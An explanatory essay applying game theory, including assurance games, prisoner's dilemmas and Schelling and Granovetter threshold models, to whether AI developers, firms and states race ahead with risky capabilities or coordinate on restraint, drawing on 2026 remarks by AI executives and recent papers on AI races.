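# Adoption of risky AI capabilities as a tipping-point coordination problem

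## The problem and the games used to describe it

AI developers, firms that use AI and governments often have to choose between adoption and restraint. Adoption means developing or deploying an AI capability before anyone knows that its risks are under control. Restraint means delaying, slowing or stopping that development or deployment. Many adopters say they would hold back if their rivals did. If they mean it, coordination is part of the obstacle to restraint. Each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so general restraint and general adoption may each be self-sustaining, with a tipping point somewhere between them. Researchers usually study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

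Two heads of leading AI companies described themselves in roughly these terms at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In another session he wished for "a slightly slower pace". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI sooner than Hassabis does, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down" was very difficult to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the Davos remarks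 as a sign that both companies want a slower pace if their competitors slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh credit Amodei with saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world", as does Transformer, but Hassabis says this in the transcripts of the World Economic Forum and of Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). More importantly, by "they" Amodei meant rivals of the United States, China above all, and not Google DeepMind. He said that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

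By September 2026 Amodei was publicly advocating "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). As at Davos, the obstacle was that if one firm slowed down, a rival might press ahead.

### Private gains and shared risks

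Adoption means different things for different actors. A developer adopts when it trains or releases a more capable model before it can show that the model is safe. A firm that uses AI adopts when it gives an AI system work or access that it cannot yet supervise. Benjamin Larsen, the World Economic Forum's AI safety lead, gave a small-scale example on a Forum podcast when he described OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can connect to their email and calendar. That access makes the assistant useful but also gives attackers more ways in. A state adopts when it funds or permits a risky line of development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two powers that each choose between pausing and racing towards artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant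 domains.

The adopter keeps most of the gain, while other people carry much of the risk. A developer that releases first collects the customers and the revenue. A user firm saves labour, and a state hopes for military or economic supremacy. If the system then fails badly, the damage also reaches people who did not adopt it. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one actor's choice on others that the actor does not pay for or get paid for.

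*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, was an early application of the idea to AI companies. It illustrates externalities with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's buyers. The three researchers expected the harms of AI to be especially hard to charge back to the company responsible. Some, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Others could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay, and future generations cannot sue. A company would therefore spend too little on preventing such harms even without competitors, and competition makes this worse because each month of delay puts the company at a disadvantage.

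A developer has some selfish reason for caution if a disaster would be big enough to harm the developer itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Each firm in their model considers only its own lost profits, but this self-interest is what makes restraint among rivals conceivable without altruism or law. Roussel and colleagues similarly assume that a state that loses control of superintelligence endangers both itself and its rival.

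### One table and three games

Two developers, A and B, decide at the same time whether to restrain or adopt. The payoffs in the table cover everything each developer cares about, including its own exposure to a disaster but not the public's exposure. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A adopts** | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

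The numbers are invented, but their order has a rationale. A firm that adopts alone takes the market but also risks disaster, so it gets 8, less than the 10 it would get if neither firm adopted. Its rival faces the same risk and makes no sales, so it gets 0. If both adopt, they split the market and face the risk, and each gets 5.

Such a game might end in an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Sitting together at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by leaving for the other shop alone.

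The two developers are in a similar position. If both restrain, a developer that switches to adoption falls from 10 to 8. If both adopt, a developer that switches to restraint falls from 5 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both developers prefer mutual restraint. The outcome in which only one adopts is not an equilibrium, since the adopter would gain by switching to restraint (from 8 to 10) and its rival would gain by adopting (from 0 to 5). A game with this structure is called an assurance game. Restraint is the better choice if the others restrain, and adoption is better if they adopt. The game is also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. The payoffs do not determine which of the two equilibria the developers will reach.

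If the lone adopter's payoff rises from 8 to 12, perhaps because being first has become more valuable, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by adopting whatever B does, getting 12 rather than 10 if B restrains and 5 rather than 0 if B adopts. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 5 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had restrained. In a prisoner's dilemma, adoption gives each actor a higher payoff whatever the others do, even though all prefer general restraint to general adoption. General adoption is therefore the only equilibrium.

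If the payoff from mutual adoption also rises, from 5 to 11, the game becomes deadlock. Adoption still gives each developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, but both now prefer mutual adoption, at 11 each, to mutual restraint, at 10 each, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Anyone who does want restraint must be someone whose interests the table leaves out. The name of the game describes only the players' preferences, and the public may prefer the opposite outcome in any of the three games. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which traps the companies in it but mostly benefits their customers, and this is one reason antitrust law forbids companies to agree to end one.

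The size of the risk can carry the same two developers through all three games. Start from the deadlock payoffs (12 for a lone adopter, 11 each for mutual adoption, 10 each for mutual restraint, 0 for a lone restrainer) and suppose that they leave disaster out. Then add a chance that adoption, by one developer or both, ends in a disaster that reduces both to zero:

| Chance of disaster | Lone adopter | Both adopt | Both restrain | Game |
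|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 | 10.45 | 10 | Deadlock |
| 12% | 10.56 | 9.68 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10 | Assurance game |

The game changes first when the risk reaches one in eleven, and again at one in six. So two people can agree on every commercial fact about AI and still disagree about which game the companies are playing if they estimate the risk differently. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models the same dependence on risk. In that model, a firm facing a high enough risk prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

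A similar shift appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Unsafe play beats safe play in every round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each per round while two safe players earn 1 each, so each round is a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk to the player. When the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two players who are always safe can expect to earn more over the whole race than two who are always unsafe. The temptation to play unsafe remains in each round, so the race as a whole is a dilemma.

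Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos counts against deadlock, since in a deadlock he would have no use for a general pause. It fits either of the other two games, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also welcomes a pause that binds everybody. Once sure that the others had stopped, a player in an assurance game would stop too, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on. Amodei's answer suggests a different game with each rival, with enforcement the obstacle for China and something closer to trust being enough for Google DeepMind. Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Writers on races between states also disagree about which of the two games applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma to the advocates of racing and rejects it, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for the trust dilemma.

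### What each game needs for a solution

The disagreement matters in practice because a remedy that works in one game can be useless in another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, promises alone achieve nothing, because even if A were certain that B would restrain, A would still get 12 by not restraining and only 10 by restraining.

One remedy is enforcement. A penalty of 3 on any developer that adopts cuts the lone adopter's payoff from 12 to 9 and the payoff from mutual adoption from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of 6 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Either penalty requires somebody who can detect adoption and collect the penalty. A government can do this to companies on its own territory, but no comparable authority governs the United States and China, which is why Amodei's answer depended so heavily on the word "enforceable".

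Repeated play is the other remedy. Suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another, and that each developer restrains until the other adopts, then adopts for good. Two such developers can expect a total of 20 each. If one instead adopts from the start, it gets 12 in the first round and 5 in every later round, for an expected 17, and its rival can expect 5. Two developers that always adopt can expect 10 each. Each developer therefore does better by restraining if its rival will restrain until provoked (20 rather than 17), and by adopting if its rival will always adopt (10 rather than 5), as in an assurance game. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. They add that if AI progress is so rapid that one developer can pull far ahead, the race looks more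 like a game played once, and retaliation comes too late to deter anyone.

An assurance game may need neither penalties nor repetition, only justified confidence in the other side. How much confidence follows from the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B restrains. Going back to the first table, restraint is worth 10*p* to A, and adoption is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better bet when

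10*p* > 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 5/7, or about 71%.

That standard is so demanding that a developer who thinks its rival is, say, 60% likely to hold back should still adopt. Neither developer in this example is reckless or greedy, and both would prefer mutual restraint, but moderate doubt about the other is enough to prevent it.

Askell and colleagues use the same comparison to identify what favours cooperation. One factor is greater trust that the other side will cooperate, which means a higher *p*. The others are a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss for whoever restrains alone, a smaller prize for adopting alone, and a worse result when everyone adopts. With the numbers used here, changing any one of these payoffs by three points in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the required confidence from 71% to 50%. Liability law and safety regulation work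 partly by making it less profitable to skimp on safety. A close race makes cooperation harder because the front-runners have more to gain from adopting alone.

The same authors regard the stag hunt as an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. But they concede that restraint comes in degrees, that a company may cut corners on safety without intending to, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word. These problems make it harder to justify confidence in a rival's restraint. They also argue that when a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust has the opposite effect. Two developers who each put the probability of the other's restraint at 75% are safely in the good equilibrium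 until news lowers one developer's estimate to 70%.

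## How rivals' adoption creates a tipping point

A developer with nine rivals has to estimate how many of them will adopt, rather than what a single rival will do, because its own best choice may depend on the number. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed choices between two options in which people care how many others choose the same one.

The economist Thomas Schelling began with an example from ice hockey. In 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was badly injured in the head by a stick, Newsweek looked into why players did not wear helmets. One player said, "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," but he went without "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everybody would wear one and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever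 anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

Newsweek mentioned vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets make a player less effective. Ridicule fades as more players wear helmets, but any loss of effectiveness remains. If ridicule is the main obstacle, the players are in an assurance game, and they would keep their helmets on once most of them had started wearing them. If the obstacle is lost effectiveness, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would take his helmet off as soon as the league stopped checking. The player's remark fits either game, as Hassabis's answer at Davos did. Schelling adds that a rule can change the payoffs just by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

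Schelling's main tool is a graph with two curves. The horizontal axis shows how many other people choose restraint. One curve shows what a person gets from restraint, and the other shows what the same person gets from adoption. If the adoption curve is higher all the way along, adoption is always the better choice, and if everybody would still prefer general restraint, the graph shows a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If the restraint curve starts below the adoption curve and ends above it, general adoption and general restraint are both equilibria, and the point where the curves cross is the tipping point. Schelling gives the example of carrying a weapon, which someone may prefer to do if everybody else is armed but not if nobody else is. He asks in passing whether the same holds for nations and nuclear weapons.

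The graph also shows when a group can gain by acting together. If everyone has adopted and a very small group switches to restraint, its members end up worse off. Members of a larger group do better because each faces fewer adopters. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off than they were under general adoption, even if nobody else follows. Outsiders gain more than the members do, because they benefit from the group's restraint while still adopting.

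There may be no group large enough to benefit from its own restraint if others don't join. In Schelling's example of a whaling quota, the crucial number is likely to be how many ships ignore the quota. If enough ships hunt without limit, the others cannot benefit from restraint, however many of them there are.

### Ten firms

Consider ten identical firms. From here on *k* has a different meaning from Schelling's: it is the number of a firm's rivals that have adopted. A firm that holds back gets 10 − 1.5*k*, and a firm that adopts gets 6 − 0.5*k*. Each rival's adoption hurts every other firm, perhaps by adding to a shared risk, but it hurts a firm that holds back three times as much, because that firm also loses customers. The gain from adopting is

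(6 − 0.5*k*) − (10 − 1.5*k*) = *k* − 4.

A firm does better by adopting if more than four of its nine rivals have adopted, and better by holding back if fewer than four have. At four, the tipping point, it does equally well either way. Universal restraint and universal adoption are therefore both equilibria. If every firm holds back, each gets 10, and a firm that adopted alone would get 6. If every firm adopts, each gets only 1.5, but a firm that held back alone would get −3.5.

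Suppose no firm has adopted at first, and then three adopt by misjudgement. Each of the other seven has three adopting rivals and would lose 1 by following. The three early adopters each have only two adopting rivals and would gain 2 by going back, so adoption dies out if they can go back without loss. If five firms adopt instead, each of the other five gains 1 by following, and the gain grows with every firm that does. Adoption then spreads to all ten, although each ends up with 1.5 instead of 10.

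Getting back takes a joint move. The table starts from general adoption and shows what happens when some of the firms restrain together.

| Firms restraining | A restrainer gets | If it went back to adoption | A remaining adopter gets | If it joined the restrainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 7 |

Four firms that restrain together get 1 each, less than the 1.5 they had before. Five get 2.5 each, so five is the smallest group that gains even if no other firm joins. But each of the five could get 3.5 by adopting again while the other four kept restraining, and the five outsiders have no reason to join. A pact of five therefore needs some way to hold its members to it.

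When six firms restrain, each of the other four can raise its payoff from 4.5 to 5.5 by joining them. Six is therefore the smallest critical coalition, meaning a group whose joint switch makes everyone else want to switch too. But a member of the six neither gains nor loses by returning to adoption, so members could leave before anyone else joined. With seven firms, a member that returned to adoption would lose 1, so the group is stable even if no one else joins.

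A bigger agreement can therefore be easier to keep than a smaller one. Schelling noticed that a group can be large enough to gain from restraint but too small to induce the rest to join, and concluded that even a game with two equilibria has an element of the prisoner's dilemma. If five of the ten firms will adopt whatever happens, the other five are in a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. They would rather all restrain than all adopt (a payoff of 2.5 against 1.5), yet each does better by adopting, regardless of what the other four do. Schelling called the many-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", meaning a tipping game with too few people to reach the tipping point.

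### Firms with different thresholds

The ten firms all have the same threshold, since each prefers to adopt once more than four rivals have. Real firms have different thresholds, so one that is short of money or thinks the risk is small may adopt when few others have, while another waits until almost all have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, took the idea of thresholds from Schelling's work on residential segregation and showed how much the outcome can depend on how thresholds are distributed across a group. In his model, a person joins once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold.

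Granovetter, a sociologist, imagined a crowd of a hundred people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. The same example works with ten firms whose thresholds for adopting a capability run from 0 to 9. The firm with threshold 0 adopts even if no rival has. One adopter is enough for the firm with threshold 1, two are enough for the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first firm would still adopt, but adoption would stop there because no other firm would adopt after seeing only one adopter.

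The group's average threshold rose only from 4.5 to 4.6. By Granovetter's way of counting, each of the ten identical firms has a threshold of 5, which is also close to the average for firms with thresholds from 0 to 9. Yet restraint by every firm is stable among the identical firms and impossible in the mixed group.

This makes it risky to infer what firms want from what they end up doing. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing one of his two almost identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Similarly, every firm in an industry may have adopted a risky capability even though only one was eager to.

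For any set of thresholds, let *F*(*n*) be the number of firms whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* firms have adopted at one moment, *F*(*n*) will have adopted at the next, and adoption stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. With thresholds from 0 to 9, *F*(*n*) = *n* + 1 for every *n* below ten, so all ten firms adopt. After the change, *F*(1) = 1 and adoption stops at one firm. But the tipping point is just one more adopter away, because *F*(2) = 3. If a second firm adopts for any reason, such as a mistake or a new chief executive, and does not quickly reverse course, the rest will follow.

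Granovetter found the same fragility with a less artificial spread of thresholds. He gave a hundred people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then varied the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its width. At most about six people joined the riot until the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly a hundred. A wider curve contains more people with very low thresholds, and at that point there were enough of them to trigger the large group with thresholds near the average.

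An actor's decision also depends on whose choices it weighs most heavily. Granovetter describes someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has, and who stays out when 48 out of 100 have joined. But suppose the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them have joined, and each friend counts as much as two strangers. The weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Similarly, a company that pays most attention to its closest competitors may pass its threshold while most of the industry is still holding back.

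The actor who starts a cascade may have little to gain from it. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) give an example with ten players, numbered 1 to 10, who can each stay put or switch. A player who stays put gets 0.91 times its number, and a player who switches gets the number of other players who have switched. Player 10 gets 9.1 by staying put and at most 9 by switching. If it switches anyway, player 1 follows because switching now gives it 1 instead of 0.91. Player 2 then follows because it gets 2 instead of 1.82, and so on until everyone has switched. No other player can start this chain, and player 10 can reverse it by switching back.

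These examples all assume that everyone acts exactly when the threshold is reached. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) relaxed that assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. In their model, the chance that a person acts is close to zero well below the threshold, one half at the threshold, and close to one well above it. With this small amount of randomness, a single missing threshold mattered much less, and most of the unpredictability Granovetter found disappeared.

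Randomness can also start a cascade in a group where nobody is willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, so all of them want to act but each waits for someone else to do so. Ten firms in that position might hold back for years and look cautious to outsiders, until one adopted a risky capability by mistake and the others followed. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, randomness had larger effects in larger groups. Its effects should therefore be stronger among the many firms that use AI than among the few that develop the most advanced systems, where the outcome may still depend on one company's threshold.

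### Why the gain from adopting rises

In the ten-firm example, the gain from adopting rises because adoption hurts the firms that hold back. Adopters do nothing for one another, and in fact each new one costs every other adopter 0.5. The gain could also rise because adopters benefit from each other. Suppose that holding back always pays 10 and that adopting pays 6 + *k*. The gain from adopting is again *k* − 4, and the tipping point is again at four adopting rivals, but the payoffs are very different:

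| Adopting rivals | Adoption hurts others: hold back | Adoption hurts others: adopt | Adopters help each other: hold back | Adopters help each other: adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |

When adopters help each other, all ten firms want the group to tip into general adoption, so any objection would have to come from outsiders. If adoption instead hurts the firms that hold back, the firms themselves have a reason to seek an agreement on restraint.

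Economists call the benefit that a product's users get from its other users a network externality, which Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed in 1985. Schelling's example is citizens' band radio, a short-range system for private users, who have almost nobody to talk to while few people own a set. Heal and Kunreuther mention eBay and Facebook. Early adopters can also help later ones by paying the costs of development. *Social Reinforcement* (2007), an earlier version of Heal and Kunreuther's paper, describes how a safer choice, unleaded petrol, spread in this way. The United States introduced it first and paid to redesign engines and refineries, which made the change easier for other countries. Filling stations in some parts of Italy then sold it before the law required them to, because German tourists needed it.

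"Clubs with Entrapment", a 2003 paper by the economist Avinash Dixit, studies the harm to those who stay out of a club. In Heal and Kunreuther's summary, people may join a club even though its existence makes them worse off. They see the same pattern in Granovetter's account of delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars. Once others joined in, a boy who refused lost status, so he joined too.

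The lecture notes *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007) describe a related case. Traders meet in pairs and can deal honestly or cheat. Suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to each trader and mutual cheating leaves each with 4. A mafia boss offers, for a fee, to punish anyone who cheats his customers. Honest trade is worth only 6 more to each trader than mutual cheating, but the boss can charge almost 10, because a trader who refuses to pay when everyone else is a customer has to stop trading and gets nothing. So everyone pays and keeps almost nothing, although each would have 4 if the boss had no customers.

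Both effects may apply to AI. A new capability may become more useful as other firms build tools for it and train people to use it, and a firm without it may also lose customers to those that have it. Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace, which suggests that firms are harmed by holding back.

Adoption can also spread because, as Heal and Kunreuther note, a choice may look less risky once people see others make it. This is a dangerous way to judge a capability whose risks nobody knows. A firm that watches five rivals adopt without an accident may lower its estimate of the risk, and a lower estimate can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But if four of the five were only following the first, their decisions provide very little evidence about safety.

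### When a rising gain produces a tipping point

Heal and Kunreuther's name for the common feature of these cases is increasing differences. A game has this property, in their strict version, if each player's gain from switching rises by at least some fixed amount, ε, whenever another player switches. Writing *g*(*k*) for the gain from adopting when *k* rivals have adopted, the condition is

*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*) ≥ ε, with ε greater than zero.

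For the ten firms, the gain ε is 1. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with the same gain, in which staying put gives a player a payoff of 4 and switching gives a payoff equal to the number of others who have switched. Five of their ten players can tip the rest, just as five adopters can tip the ten firms out of general restraint. The tipping point is the same even though the two games have quite different payoffs, because it depends only on the gain.

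They prove that if a game has increasing differences, enough players, and equilibria both where everyone adopts and where no one does, then some group can tip the others without including nearly everyone. Each rival that adopts reduces a firm's loss from adopting by at least ε, so a group can tip the rest once its size multiplied by ε is greater than the largest loss any firm would suffer by adopting alone. For the ten firms, that loss is 4 and ε is 1, so five adopters are enough. If ε were one half, it would take nine, leaving only one firm to tip.

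The proof assumes that no adoption and full adoption are both equilibria, but a rising gain from adoption does not guarantee that. The next table shows what else can happen when the ten firms' payoffs change.

| Gain from adopting | With no adopting rivals | With nine adopting rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* − 4 | −4 | 5 | Two equilibria and a tipping point |
| *k* + 1 | 1 | 10 | Everyone adopts |
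| *k* − 10 | −10 | −1 | Nobody adopts |
| 4 − *k* | 4 | −5 | Four or five firms adopt |

The last row shows why tipping needs a rising gain. In that row, the gain from adopting falls as more firms adopt, perhaps because the first adopters take the best customers. Once five firms have adopted, a sixth would lose by adopting, and if two of the five stopped using the capability, others would want to take their place. The group therefore settles at a mix of adopters and non-adopters and returns to it after a disturbance. A tipping point exists only if adopting is a bad choice when few rivals have adopted and a good one when many have, so the gain must rise somewhere in between.

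But the gain from adopting can rise with each rival that adopts and still never change sign. If every adopter's payoff is 5 higher, adopting pays 11 − 0.5*k* and the gain becomes *k* + 1, so a firm does better to adopt whatever its rivals do. Each firm gets 6.5 if all adopt and 10 if none do, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each rival that adopts still adds 1 to the gain, as before. If every adopter's payoff is instead 6 lower than it was originally, the gain becomes *k* − 10. It still rises with each adopter, but with only nine rivals it stays negative, so a firm never does better by adopting.

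Schelling drew a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff curves get closer together as more people show restraint, and pointed out that a smaller inducement is then enough to keep them doing so. If a firm gains *k* + 1 by adopting when *k* of its rivals have adopted, a fine of slightly more than 1 would stop any firm from adopting first, while a firm whose nine rivals had all adopted would hold back only if the fine were more than 10. So acting early can greatly reduce the fine needed to enforce restraint, even where there is no tipping point.

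Evidence that companies feel more pressure to adopt as their rivals do so is therefore compatible with both a gain of *k* − 4 and a gain of *k* + 1. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what a company does when few or none of its rivals have adopted. If it holds back of its own accord, the group may have a tipping point. If it adopts even then, it would keep adopting after all the others had stopped.

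## When racing and restraint can both be stable

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it an assurance game mostly agree that a company would race if its rivals were racing, but disagree about whether it would keep racing if they stopped. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most public discussion takes the first model for granted, and that the dilemma describes a nuclear arms race but not the AI race.

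### Does racing pay when nobody else races?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) presents the dilemma as a theorem with five premises: (1) several actors decide independently; (2) each chooses between restraint and acceleration, and acceleration harms the others; (3) each does better by accelerating, whatever the others do; (4) all of them would still prefer general restraint to general acceleration; and (5) nobody can enforce an agreement. Under these premises, general acceleration is the only equilibrium, and it lasts until the structure of the game changes.

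The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Dasdan concedes in the proof that, without it, general restraint may be stable as well. Dasdan supports the premise with two cases. If rivals show restraint, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage and may capture the whole market. If rivals accelerate, a developer that shows restraint becomes obsolete. The second case also holds in an assurance game, so only the first supports the dilemma.

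That first case fits badly with the rest of the argument. Dasdan argues that even the likely winner would prefer general restraint, because a hurried winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning negative. But a developer that expects winning to leave it worse off has no reason to accelerate while its rivals hold back. Dasdan could reply that a developer without competitors need not hurry. If it waits until it has the system under control, though, it is no longer taking the risk that restraint is meant to prevent.

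The theorem is more defensible if companies disregard the risk of catastrophe, which Dasdan allows for. They would still waste money on duplicate research, bidding wars for staff, and data centres that better algorithms might devalue, so they might all prefer to slow down together while each gained by speeding up. That is a consistent prisoner's dilemma, but the loss is mainly commercial.

Dasdan also counts bank runs among the cases where the harmful choice is better for each player whatever others do. But in the standard model of bank runs, by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in does better to leave it in too, so a run and a calm bank are both equilibria. A similar problem affects Dasdan's extension of the theorem to companies that choose how much to invest. More investment brings an advantage "as long as competitors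 are advancing", but that is also true in an assurance game.

### Counting the racer's own risks

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) fails even on selfish grounds. That case rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI, meaning AI agents at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to start.

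On these assumptions the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which the two authors then revise in three steps:

| Step | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add deterrence and cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that the winner shares. The winner might lose control of its AI, or a rival might start a war to avoid being dominated. Speed also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing tolerable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they learn less from it.

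The second revision is that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one may be hard to get when rivals can steal or sabotage the leading system. The third is that deterrence and safety agreements could make mutual restraint more valuable.

Only the third revision produces an assurance game. After the first, racing still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. After the second, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival would be a reason to race. The two authors use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking in the third revision depends on cooperation having some value beyond avoiding a race.

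Their tables subtract the risks of catastrophe only when both sides race, but a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. Once the winner's advantage is in doubt, subtracting any amount for that risk makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, so they didn't need the third revision.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by changing its incentives and beliefs. It takes no position on how to treat a rival who is certain to race. With the final payoffs, restraint is the better bet if the chance that the rival restrains is more than one in three. A government that dismisses that chance and races may cause its rival to race.

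Self-interest restrains firms less than this suggests once a race is under way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one caused it, so a firm that drops out still faces the risk from those that carry on. Racing can therefore be rational even when winning has a negative expected value.

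In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model therefore gives little support to the view that full speed is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh derive the payoffs from a race that unfolds over time. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so one unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability.

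Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, and the level it has reached is the safety threshold. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold, but above it a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger at once, because existing capabilities remain risky until safety research catches up.

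Before a disaster, a firm earns profits at the rate

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at the rate *α* and lowers its rival's at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms profit when they advance together. Development has no direct cost. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

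Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing rule, under which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing rule. Under the pacing rule, firms that are level advance to the safety threshold and then move with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. A trailing firm that develops at full speed may therefore be following the pacing rule, so its speed alone does not show that it would refuse to pace after catching up.

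Which rule is stable depends on what the two authors call the effective hazard, written *λ* here. It is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much as the actual race, in which the hazard may change along the way. Their first theorem gives three ranges:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
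- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and the rule of always racing is not.

The lower limit comes from comparing what the two firms get if they act alike. For firms that start level at the threshold, the values per unit of initial profit are

joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

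joint racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

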